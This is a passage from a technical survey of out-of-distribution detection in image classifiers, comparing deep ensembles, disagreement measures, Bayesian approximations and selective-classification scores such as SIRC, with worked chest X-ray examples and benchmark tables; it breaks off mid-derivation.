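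This comparison covers only measures of disagreement, so it does not show that mutual information beats plain confidence or entropy. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz found the reverse on their ImageNet classes. The results may conflict because the two studies used different outliers or different ensembles, but neither study's results show which difference is responsible. Hofman and colleagues (2025) caution that the result may depend on the kind of shift in these datasets.

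### Whether outlier detection measures epistemic uncertainty

Many papers use OOD detection as a general test of epistemic uncertainty. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether it is a suitable one. The paper compares OOD detection with a more direct measure called regret, which is how much worse the network's prediction is than the best possible one. Mutual information is a Bayesian network's estimate of its regret under the usual training loss.

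To compute the regret, one has to know the true class probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues approximated them with images that many people had labelled, including the CIFAR-10 test images with about 50 labels each. If 80% of the annotators call an image a cat and 20% a dog, and the network gives these classes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the regret is

0.8 · log(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.05) = 0.14

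A good epistemic score should be high on images with high regret. Ranking 14 methods by this ability and by OOD detection gave almost unrelated orders on CIFAR-10, with rank correlations of 0.18 for near OOD and 0.04 for far OOD, where 1 would mean the same order. Repeating the regret test with another random seed gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.93, so noise does not explain the difference. The near and far OOD rankings on CIFAR-10 were similar to each other, with a correlation of 0.92. On the five specialised image collections where the regret ranking was also stable, the median correlation between the regret and OOD rankings was 0.21, but for estimating ages from photographs it was 0.64 for near OOD and 0.47 for far OOD.

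Paplhám and colleagues explain the mismatch by the two tasks' different ideal scores. For detecting outliers, the best possible score at an input x is the ratio

p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

of how common x is among the outliers to how common it is among familiar inputs. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more outliers at the same false-alarm rate. The ratio does not involve the labels or the network's predictions at all. With more and more training data, a network's epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero, but familiar and unfamiliar inputs remain as different as they were.

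OOD detection is the right thing to test when building a filter, but a method that does well at it may be bad at finding in-distribution inputs that the model handles poorly.

### The choice of outliers and the hidden threshold

The ratio also shows how much depends on which outliers a benchmark uses. In the earlier example with one feature z, two equally common classes are Gaussians with variance 1 and means −2 and +2. Suppose one benchmark spreads its outliers evenly from −10 to 10, and another draws them from a Gaussian with variance 1 centred between the classes.

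| Position z | Confidence | Ideal score, outliers spread evenly | Ideal score, outliers between the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (midway between the classes) | 0.50 | 0.93 | 7.4 |
| 2 (centre of a class) | 0.9997 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 8 (far beyond one class) | above 0.9999 | 16 million | 0.000002 |

The input at 8 is by far the most suspicious of the three in the first benchmark, but the least suspicious in the second. Confidence rises steadily with distance from 0, so it ranks inputs in the ideal order in the second benchmark, where its AUROC is 0.86. The same classifier's confidence has an AUROC of 0.20 in the first. We can't predict from either figure how well confidence would detect a third kind of outlier, such as the fractures seen at a particular hospital.

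Real benchmarks also differ, though less than this. A single network's AUROC was 0.912 on the far outliers for CIFAR-10 and 0.779 on those for ImageNet. The two 2026 comparisons also used photographs of everyday objects and residual networks, a design about ten years old, so they give little guidance on other kinds of data or architectures.

AUROC is also a poor guide to performance at a single threshold. The single network of Zamyatin and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.893 and let through 32% of the outliers. The ordinary network of Belghazi and Lopez-Paz had an only slightly lower AUROC, 0.869, but let through 62% while accepting nearly the same share of familiar images. The two metrics can also rank methods differently. BatchEnsemble had a lower AUROC than the single network but a slightly better (lower) FPR95, although both differences were within the margin of error.

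The *probly* summary tables do not include FPR95, so someone setting τ cannot tell from them whether the ensemble's rise from 0.777 to 0.783 on near-OOD images would filter out noticeably more outliers or no more at all.

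## Experiments on why ensembles do better

Ensembles detected outliers better than single networks in most of the benchmark comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. There are two competing explanations. One is that the training data determine the members' predictions on familiar films but not on fractures, so the members disagree about fractures, which gives a signal that no single network can provide. The other is that each member already has a useful but noisy score, and averaging removes some of the noise. Averaging also makes the prediction more accurate, and more accurate classifiers tend to have better scores, so a large enough single network might do just as well.

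A small calculation shows how averaging can help even when disagreement is uninformative. Suppose a score is centred on 0 for ID inputs and on 1 for OOD inputs. Inputs of each kind differ among themselves with a variance of 0.5, and each network adds its own random error, also with a variance of 0.5. If all these variations are Gaussian, averaging the scores of M networks gives

AUROC = Φ(1 / √(1 + 1/M))

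where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The AUROC is 0.76 for one network and 0.82 for five, and it can never exceed 0.84. The members disagree equally about ID and OOD inputs here, so a threshold on disagreement would do no better than chance.

### Disagreement at equal uncertainty

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement adds anything to the uncertainty of the individual members. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p by

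U(p) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

which is 0 when one class has all the probability. The ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

U(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ U(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + Σₖ Varₘ(pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾)

The variance term is their measure of diversity. If two members predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.50, of which 0.02 is the members' average uncertainty and 0.48 is diversity. They repeated the analysis with mutual information as the measure.

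Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Diversity was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, as the disagreement account predicts. But the individual members were also less certain about the shifted images, so Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. Among these, diversity was nearly identical for familiar and shifted images. Given the members' average uncertainty, their disagreement therefore provides little further information about whether an image is shifted.

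This result applies only to covariate shift. The shifted images were newly collected photographs of the same classes, ImageNet pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, and artificially corrupted images. None of them showed a new class, whereas a fracture film does.

### Disagreement against averaged scores

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested ensembles on new classes. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and used nine OOD datasets for testing. The table gives the FPR95 for three of these datasets and the average over all nine.

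| Score | Similar ImageNet classes | Varied photographs | Plants | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, confidence | 82.2% | 71.4% | 60.8% | 66.6% |
| Single network, entropy | 82.3% | 70.8% | 59.2% | 62.1% |
| Single network, energy | 82.6% | 62.2% | 46.2% | 47.7% |
| Ensemble, confidence | 81.3% | 68.4% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 80.9% | 67.8% | 57.2% | 58.0% |
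| Ensemble, average member entropy | 80.4% | 66.5% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 84.2% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 78.8% |
| Ensemble, average energy | 80.5% | 57.4% | 40.1% | 43.4% |

Mutual information, which measures only disagreement between ensemble members, did worst. On some datasets its FPR95 was 30 to 40 percentage points higher than that of a single network's entropy. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction equals the average member entropy plus mutual information, so comparing these two entropies isolates the effect of disagreement. The average member entropy, which doesn't include disagreement, had an average FPR95 of 57.5%, better than the single network's 62.1%. Adding mutual information raised it slightly, to 58.0%.

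Mutual information is high only when ensemble members are confident in different answers. Most outliers made each member uncertain, which limited how much they could disagree. The exception was a dataset of images selected because a trained network was confident about them. Mutual information was the best score on that dataset, so disagreement can help detect outliers that individual members' confidence misses.

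Xia and Bouganis conclude that ensemble members are noisy outlier detectors that make different mistakes, so averaging any good score should help. Averaging energy gave the best overall result. But switching a single network from entropy to energy lowered the FPR95 by 14.4 points, while going from one network to five with energy lowered it by only another 4.3. Every method let through at least 80% of the outliers from similar ImageNet classes.

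Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five DenseNet-121 networks on ImageNet from different random starts to measure how much detection performance varies between them. The networks' accuracies differed by only 0.2 percentage points, but with confidence as the score, their FPR95 on photographs of plants ranged from 55.7% to 61.0%. With RankFeat, a detector that removes the dominant component of a network's features before scoring, it ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%.

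Averaging the logits or features of four networks before computing the score lowered the mean FPR95 from 58.4% to 53.4% for confidence and from 63.1% to 40.9% for RankFeat. RankFeat, the noisier detector, improved much more, as the averaging account predicts. Results also varied less between ensembles than between single networks, partly because any two sets of four networks drawn from the same five share at least three. Averaging across two vision transformers also helped, reducing the share of plants let through from 59.3% to 49.0% with energy as the score.

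### Ensembles against larger networks

If an ensemble does better because it classifies better, a larger network with the same accuracy should do as well. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one network four times as wide. The ensemble and the wider network both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set with the same classes.

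They then calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18 for every image. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles or two single networks of similar performance. The two therefore tended to help on the same images.

A broader comparison used 137 existing networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Accuracy on familiar images predicted accuracy on shifted ones in almost the same way for single networks and ensembles. Ensembles were more accurate on shifted images, by about as much as their accuracy on familiar images would predict.

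Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a related result for random-feature regressors. Such a model passes its input through D randomly chosen functions and learns only how to combine them:

h(x) = (1/√D) Σᵢ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x)

The ωᵢ are random and fixed, and training sets the θᵢ. When each member has more features than there are training examples, it can fit every example exactly. The average of infinitely many such members is the same function, h_∞, as a single model with infinitely many features. The variance among members is therefore

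E[(h(x) − h_∞(x))²]

This is the expected squared change in a member's prediction from making that member infinitely wide. It measures sensitivity to model size, which need not match how unusual x is. The proof covers regression with little or no regularisation, but not networks that learn their features. Experiments with small neural networks showed a similar but weaker pattern.

Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling a network's width did not reproduce the ensemble's gain, but they tested only this one increase. Their finding does not necessarily contradict that of Abe and colleagues, who chose a single network that performed as well as the ensemble. A larger network may be able to match an ensemble even if doubling the width is not enough, though Abe and colleagues note that training such a network is not always straightforward.

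Results are less uniform for inputs from new classes. Fang and colleagues compared an ensemble of three DenseNet-121 networks (23.9 million parameters in total) with a single ResNet-50 (25.6 million). On four OOD datasets for ImageNet, the ensemble's FPR95 was 2 to 4 points lower when the score was confidence and 4 to 10 points lower when it was energy. With GradNorm, a score based on the size of the network's gradients, the ResNet-50 generally did better. Results on CIFAR-10 also depended on the detector and the outliers. The ensemble and the ResNet-50 used different architectures, so neither size nor ensembling alone explains the differences.

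In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis (2023) trained five sizes each of EfficientNet and MobileNet-V2, two families of efficient image classifiers, and compared single networks with pairs, using energy as the score. Larger networks usually let through fewer outliers, though larger EfficientNets, for example, did not always detect plants better. Pairing two networks of the same size reliably lowered the FPR95.

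### When disagreement collapses

Averaging can also hide disagreement. Suppose four members predict the probability of cardiomegaly in a film as 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01. Their mutual information is 0.637 nats. If we average each confident "yes" with a confident "no" and treat each pair as one member, both pairs predict 0.50 and the mutual information is 0. The overall average is 0.50 either way, so the pairing doesn't affect a threshold on confidence.

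Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, regrouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in steps, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on images of house numbers shrank, and the AUROC based on it fell modestly. The number of groups also fell, so part of the decline may come from measuring disagreement among fewer predictions.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages many internal predictions, much as an ensemble does, so the members of an ensemble of large networks disagree less. In ensembles of ten MNIST networks, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, both on digits and on pictures of clothing. The AUROC still rose slightly, because the ranking of inputs can stay the same even when all the values shrink. But a mutual information threshold chosen for small networks would accept too many outliers if applied to large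 ones. Kirsch notes that other mechanisms could also explain the shrinkage.

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that the ranking failed in some experiments. They trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks, and also dropout networks, on varying amounts of CIFAR-10 data, with house numbers as outliers. Large networks trained on little data had low mutual information and an AUROC below 0.5, although one would expect them to disagree the most because many settings of their weights fit the data. The AUROC was also below 0.5 for small networks trained on a lot of data. Large networks trained on a lot of data, the more usual combination in practice, detected outliers well.

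Ensemble members also disagree less as in-distribution training data accumulate, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not be enough to detect outliers.

Ensembles can lack disagreement for reasons other than size. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that make predictions about linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. Each layer mixes an item's features with those of its neighbours, and independently trained members made very similar predictions. In the main classification tests, ensembles of five raised the likelihood of the correct labels by less than 1% over single networks, compared with about 20% on image benchmarks. These tests did not measure outlier detection, but they are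 a reason not to assume that results from images carry over to other data.

### Adding disagreement to a trained network

Training several networks takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to build an ensemble from one. These attempts also test whether adding disagreement improves detection. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* lists as open questions whether varying only the last layer can recover most of an ensemble's benefit and whether the collapse in large models can be reversed with little compute. In tests by Zamyatin and colleagues, BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, behaved like a single network.

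In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and colleagues (2026) kept a trained network fixed and added many output layers, called heads. Heads that learn the same task from the same features tend to become alike, so the researchers penalized correlations between the heads' internal activations, which pushes the heads to respond differently to inputs. Each input passes through the main network only once.

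On a small CIFAR-10 network with ten heads, the penalty raised the variance between members' predictions on familiar images from 0.00005 to 0.0093, compared with 0.0221 for a deep ensemble. Calibration also improved, but detection became worse. The AUROC for detecting unseen CIFAR-10 classes by mutual information fell from 0.644 to 0.591, below the 0.623 obtained from a single network's confidence.

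Diversity among the heads helped more with a stronger network. With 32 heads on a ResNet-18, the method had an AUROC of 0.858 on near OOD and 0.912 on far OOD. Ordinary confidence from the same network was about as good, at 0.859 and 0.909, and the distance to the nearest training examples was better, at 0.887 and 0.934. At the 95% threshold, the heads let through 66% of the near outliers, while ordinary confidence let through 53%.

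Fang and colleagues found that ensembles made by randomly perturbing one network's weights detected outliers less well than independently trained networks. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, adds a repair step:

1. Add random changes to the weights of one hidden layer.
2. Refit the next layer by least squares, so that its outputs on a set of familiar images stay close to the original ones.
3. Repeat with other random changes, and average the resulting networks' predictions.

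The repair cancels most of the effect of the changes on familiar inputs. It may not cancel the effect on an unfamiliar input whose features respond differently to the changes, so the ensemble members can disagree on that input. Quint used the entropy of the averaged prediction as the score.

| ID data and method | Accuracy | Near OOD: AUROC | Far OOD: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, perturbed and repaired | 95.6% | 0.916 | 0.951 |
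| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| ImageNet, original network's confidence | 81.1% | 0.735 | 0.860 |
| ImageNet, perturbed without repair | – | 0.725 | 0.844 |
| ImageNet, perturbed and repaired | 80.8% | 0.765 | 0.879 |
| ImageNet, distance in feature space | – | 0.788 | 0.926 |

On CIFAR-10, the method also had a lower FPR95 on near OOD than the deep ensemble, 33.1% against 40.4%. Better classification cannot explain these gains, because the method was less accurate than the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 and less accurate than the original network on ImageNet. The gains are the best evidence here that the right kind of disagreement can help, but they do not prove it, because the entropy of an average also includes the members' own uncertainty, and the ImageNet baseline used confidence instead of entropy.

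Building the CIFAR-10 ensemble added at most about 100 seconds to the 8,010 seconds needed to train the original network. Running it takes no less compute than running a deep ensemble with the same number of members, because each member still has to process each input.

### Which explanation fits where

For new classes at ImageNet scale, the evidence favours averaging as the reason ensembles do better. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between members, was the worst score, and adding it to the average entropy did not help. The noisiest detector also gained most from averaging. Disagreement is more useful on CIFAR-10, where mutual information reached AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.87 in the earlier benchmarks. But the members' individual uncertainty may already contain much of that signal, as Abe and colleagues found for covariate shift.

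Good evidence suggests that a larger single network can replace an ensemble under covariate shift. This is doubtful for new classes, because enlarging a network did not reliably improve their detection. With enough compute for several networks, it therefore makes sense to average a good single-network score over them and to test mutual information as an optional extra.

Adding members to an ensemble changes its accuracy, the noise in its scores and how much the members disagree all at once, and no study here fully separates the three. Abe and colleagues matched performance but did not test new classes. Fang and colleagues matched the number of parameters but compared different architectures. A cleaner test would compare an ensemble with a single network of the same design and accuracy, using the same score, on outliers from new classes.

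### Running fewer members

An ensemble need not run every member on every input. If the first network gives a film a confidence far above τ, a second opinion is unlikely to change the decision. In their 2023 paper, Xia and Bouganis use this to build a cascade of two networks:

1. Run the first network on every input.
2. If the score is well above or well below the threshold, accept or reject the input at once.
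3. If the score is close to the threshold, run the second network and use the combined score.

The range of close scores was chosen to contain about 20% of familiar images, so the cascade takes about 1.2 passes per familiar image instead of two. Both networks still need training. The final threshold is set on the whole cascade's scores, and a large change in this threshold requires a new range.

In a selective classification test on ImageNet with ResNet-50 networks, they measured how many images each system could answer while keeping errors at 5%.

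| System | Images answered | Operations per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 54.2% | 4.1 billion | 39.7 ms |
| Ensemble of two | 57.5% | 8.2 billion | 84.2 ms |
| Cascade of two | 57.0% | 4.9 billion | 50.6 ms |

The cascade kept most of the ensemble's gain while using about a fifth more computation than a single network. It can save less computation in outlier detection, because many outliers score near the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, so more of them need the second network. In tests where half the images were outliers, this slowed some cascades so much that they were less efficient than a larger single network. Using the mixed stream of incoming images to choose which range of scores to send to the second network restored the advantage and required no labels. The slowdown is also smaller when outliers are rare.

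## Tests that separate an uncertain label from an unfamiliar input

Averaging several networks makes a confidence score less noisy, but the score still measures how clearly one known class is favoured over the others. Whether an input comes from the training distribution is a different question, and it is the one a filter for unfamiliar inputs has to settle. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that no refinement of the score can make it measure this. They tested networks on inputs for which the two questions have different answers.

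Chest X-rays can show both kinds of mismatch. An in-distribution film with signs of both cardiomegaly and pneumothorax should get a confidence near 0.5. An out-of-distribution film of a fracture may get 0.95 if something in it resembles the pattern the network uses to recognise cardiomegaly. A threshold of 0.75 would then reject the first film and accept the second. Other researchers reply that rejecting the ambiguous film is often correct, because the filter's purpose is to prevent wrong answers.

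### Familiar images with several valid labels

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many photographs show objects from several of its classes. Li and colleagues used existing human annotations to find these photographs and scored them with five networks, ranging in size from a ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on images from across the internet. Their outliers came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from a larger version of ImageNet, in classes that do not overlap with the usual 1,000.

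The networks' predictions were much less certain for the multi-label photographs than for other ImageNet photographs. The AUROC for separating multi-label photographs from the outliers was only about 0.6, so the scores hardly distinguished familiar images that had two correct labels from unfamiliar images that had no correct label.

Ambiguous images also force the threshold down, which lets more outliers through. Suppose one familiar film in ten is ambiguous, with confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, and the rest have confidences above 0.8. To accept 95% of familiar films, τ has to be 0.6, and the fracture film with a confidence of 0.60 passes. Without the ambiguous films, τ could be above 0.8.

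### Unfamiliar images with confident labels

Li and colleagues tested the opposite mismatch with pictures of striped surfaces from Textures, a dataset of close-up patterns. The ImageNet networks were about as certain of these as of familiar photographs, and every logit-based score performed at about chance level. This may be because ImageNet's classes include several striped animals. Li and colleagues chose stripes as an example, and the networks did better on Textures as a whole.

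Two small experiments by Li and colleagues show that a network can fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In the first, they trained a network on cars and trucks from CIFAR-10 and gave it pictures of dogs. It classified many dogs as trucks, with the same spread of confidences as real trucks, so no threshold could separate them. In the second, they trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs were almost identical to its features for cats, and a distance-based score had an AUROC of 0.537. The network had only needed features that distinguish cats from vehicles, and dogs share those features.

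A wider test covered 14 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and three outlier datasets. Confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the other logit-based scores also had average FPR95s over 60%. The table shows three of the networks.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD: confidence | ImageNet-OOD: maximum logit | Textures: confidence | Textures: maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
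| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Li and colleagues attribute these figures to outliers with low uncertainty. The ambiguous familiar images must contribute too, since they lower the threshold used to count outliers for FPR95.

The language test used BART, a model trained on the MultiNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, the FPR95 was 95% to 96%, which is no better than chance. On QNLI, which consists of questions and sentences from Wikipedia, the FPR95 was 83% to 88% in the paper's table but above 92% in its text.

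The SNLI result is less damaging than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI. This is covariate shift, so the model may well be right about many of the sentences it accepts. The filter does not detect the new source, but we cannot infer from this how many wrong answers it lets through.

### Larger networks

Li and colleagues tested how well a network's features can separate familiar images from outliers by training a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet and the outliers. A real filter cannot be built this way, because it would need the outliers in advance. The researchers treat 1 minus the classifier's AUROC as an error that no score based on the same features can remove. Larger networks learn more varied features, so they might eventually separate familiar images from all kinds of outliers, but on ImageNet-OOD the error was still over 5% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2,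 the largest of 12 networks. This limit applies to linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might do better.

The best practical score stayed well below this limit at every size. Much of the gap came from features that carry no information about the outliers. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class centre, adjusted for how much features vary in each direction. Li and colleagues raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average over four networks by keeping only the directions that best revealed the outliers. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on wildlife photographs, so choosing them requires knowing which outliers will arrive.

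Some of the benefit of scale may also come from pretraining data that includes the outliers. In a comparison of 54 networks, those pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet improved abruptly on ImageNet-OOD, whose photographs come from that larger version.

### More data and Bayesian uncertainty

Bayesian methods separate uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about the model. Li and colleagues argue that this separation doesn't solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs, because uncertainty about the model still concerns labels and would vanish with unlimited familiar data, even though outliers would still exist.

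They tested this with a last-layer Laplace approximation. They took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, fitted a linear layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and placed a Gaussian distribution over the layer's weights. As they added training images, the Gaussian narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

The formula for the two-class Laplace confidence shows why. In an invented example, a familiar film and a fracture film both have an average logit difference of 3, so a single network gives each a confidence of 0.953. The variance is ten times larger for the fracture film, and it is inversely proportional to the number of training films.

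| Training films | Variance: familiar, fracture | Confidence: familiar | Confidence: fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4, 40 | 0.867 | 0.676 |
| 1,000 | 0.4, 4 | 0.942 | 0.867 |
| 10,000 | 0.04, 0.4 | 0.952 | 0.942 |

The fracture always scores lower, but the difference falls from 0.19 to about 0.01. Ordinary differences between films then largely determine the ranking, as they do for a single network.

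The experiment is narrow because it had three classes, varied only the last layer and used confidence as the score. The disagreement scores that Fellaji and Pennerath tested, by contrast, still worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data. The argument about unlimited data is sound, like D'Angelo and Henning's related argument about exact posteriors, but we can't infer from it how much detection suffers at realistic dataset sizes.

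*Position* (2026) adds that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of ensemble members, or 1.39 for four members. This limit may not matter much in practice, since the four-member ensemble that Zamyatin and colleagues tested stayed far below it on house numbers.

### Training on outliers and modelling the data

Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure, which includes some outliers in training, lowered a network's classification accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without a set of outlier photographs. Exposure improved detection on most test sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But it lowered accuracy on familiar images, and by over 10% on covariate-shifted images, which included corrupted photographs and CIFAR-10 classes from other collections. The training taught the network to be uncertain about a wide range of images,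 including some it could otherwise have classified.

In one experiment, adding a "none of these" class worked only when the training outliers resembled the ones the network met later. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the training outliers were cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as outliers but had trouble with hamsters and mice. However, it was trained on only two classes of outlier. Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on a large, varied set of outliers, and it clearly beat ordinary confidence.

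One could instead model the training distribution and reject inputs with low density. Li and colleagues give a simple example where this is not optimal. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same variance. Scoring inputs by the true density of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.855, while treating larger values as more suspicious gives 0.921. Density does worse because it also penalises inputs far below 0, where outliers almost never occur. Choosing the better rule requires knowing where the outliers are, which cannot be determined from the familiar data alone.

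The same conflict appeared with images. A density model of ImageNet features detected ImageNet-OOD images better when it was made to fit the familiar data less well. A diffusion model, a kind of image generator, failed badly on Textures but did reasonably well on wildlife photographs.

### Judging the filter by the wrong answers it stops

All these tests count a rejected familiar image as an error. Xia and Bouganis questioned that assumption three years earlier, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022). They argue that rejecting a familiar image does no harm if the network would have misclassified it. A filter should therefore separate the familiar inputs that the network classifies correctly from both outliers and misclassified familiar inputs.

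In their version of selective classification, accepting an input costs

- 0 if it is in-distribution and the answer is right,
- β if it is in-distribution and the answer is wrong,
- 1 − β if it is out-of-distribution.

The selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs. Risk@95 is the selective risk at the threshold that accepts 95% of the correctly classified familiar inputs. Another metric is the area under the curve of selective risk against the share of those inputs accepted. Developers can choose β but not the share of outliers in the stream.

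Xia and Bouganis tested ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using nine outlier datasets. The networks misclassified 19% of familiar images. The middle columns below give the shares of mistakes and of outliers accepted at the 95% threshold. The last two columns give the share of accepted answers that would be wrong, calculated from these rates, if 1,000 familiar images were mixed with 100 or 1,000 outliers.

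| Score | Mistakes accepted | Outliers accepted | Wrong answers, 100 outliers | Wrong answers, 1,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52.1% | 43.3% | 15.6% | 40.9% |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% | 15.5% | 38.7% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 17.9% | 38.7% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 19.5% | 40.8% |
| SIRC (combined score) | 54.0% | 30.1% | 14.7% | 34.4% |

ViM adds a residual to the energy score. The residual measures how far the features fall outside their usual directions of variation. Both ViM and energy accept fewer outliers than confidence, but they accept far more of the network's mistakes. Energy leads to fewer wrong answers than confidence only if outliers make up more than about 30% of the stream.

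Energy does well on the usual OOD metrics partly because of this weakness. These metrics count misclassified familiar images as inputs to accept, so rating those images more highly improves the result. Xia and Bouganis found that this explained energy's advantage over confidence on wildlife photographs, since energy was no better at separating the outliers from correctly classified images. Energy's large lead in the ensemble experiments is therefore a weaker reason to prefer it when the aim is to avoid wrong answers.

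Which test accepts fewer outliers also depends on the kind of outlier. When the outliers were ImageNet classes similar to the familiar ones, the confidence test accepted 59.7% of them and the energy test accepted 68.7%. When they were microscope images of bowel tissue, the confidence test accepted 30.3% and the energy test 5.0%.

### A score that combines confidence with the features

Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC to catch more outliers without losing the ability of confidence to reveal mistakes. It combines a main score S₁, such as confidence or negative entropy, with a second score S₂ that depends only on the features:

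C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

Here S₁ᵐᵃˣ is the highest possible value of S₁, which is 1 for confidence. S₂ can be the size of the feature vector or the negative residual, and low values suggest an outlier. The constants a = μ − 3s and b = 1/s depend only on the mean μ and standard deviation s of S₂ on familiar data, so fitting them requires no outliers.

Suppose a film has a confidence of 0.90. If its S₂ is average, the exponential is 0.05 and C is −0.105, so the ranking depends almost entirely on confidence. If its S₂ is four standard deviations below average, the exponential is 2.72 and C is −0.372. An average film would need a confidence of about 0.65 to score that low. If τ is set so that an average film needs a confidence of 0.75 to be accepted, SIRC rejects the unusual film.

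The version of SIRC in the table uses entropy and the residual. It accepted about as many mistakes as entropy alone but eight percentage points fewer outliers. On similar ImageNet classes, where the residual was worse than guessing, it did about as well as entropy. An outlier whose confidence rounds to exactly 1 still passes the version based on confidence, because the difference from the maximum is zero.

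### Comparing scores across several causes of error

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make the same case for a wider range of inputs. They point out that most OOD papers aim to detect a classifier's failures but test whether a score predicts an outlier label that does not depend on the classifier. The label is also ambiguous under covariate shift, since people can disagree about how blurred an image must be to count as an outlier.

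They recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds. Unlike an AUROC for detecting mistakes, AURC also reflects the classifier's accuracy. This matters when a method changes the classifier, because a worse classifier may make more mistakes that are easy to detect and so get a better AUROC.

The table gives their results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with AURC as a percentage. In the test with images from new classes, they left out familiar images that the network misclassified, so that the result would depend on the outliers.

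| Test images | Confidence | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| New kinds of object within known categories | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

Confidence did best when the correct label was among the known classes, and outlier detectors did only slightly better than confidence on new classes. Across all the datasets, no method consistently beat confidence, whether it came from a single network or from dropout. Mutual information from dropout had no particular advantage on new classes, where uncertainty about the model should be highest.

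Rounding errors can hide how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For one CIFAR-10 transformer, standard 32-bit arithmetic caused rounding errors in 82% of cases, and the AUROC for this task was 0.859. With 64-bit arithmetic it was 0.949, a larger gain than many new methods offer.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) similarly found that ranking monitors for safety-critical systems by how well they detected OOD inputs did not identify the one that was best at catching errors.

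### The best filter needs both kinds of information

A theorem connects the two positions. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, ask for the filter that minimises a weighted sum of two quantities, the error rate on accepted familiar inputs and the share of outliers accepted. The filter must accept at least a share t of familiar inputs. If the outliers have weight a and the errors 1 − a, the best score is

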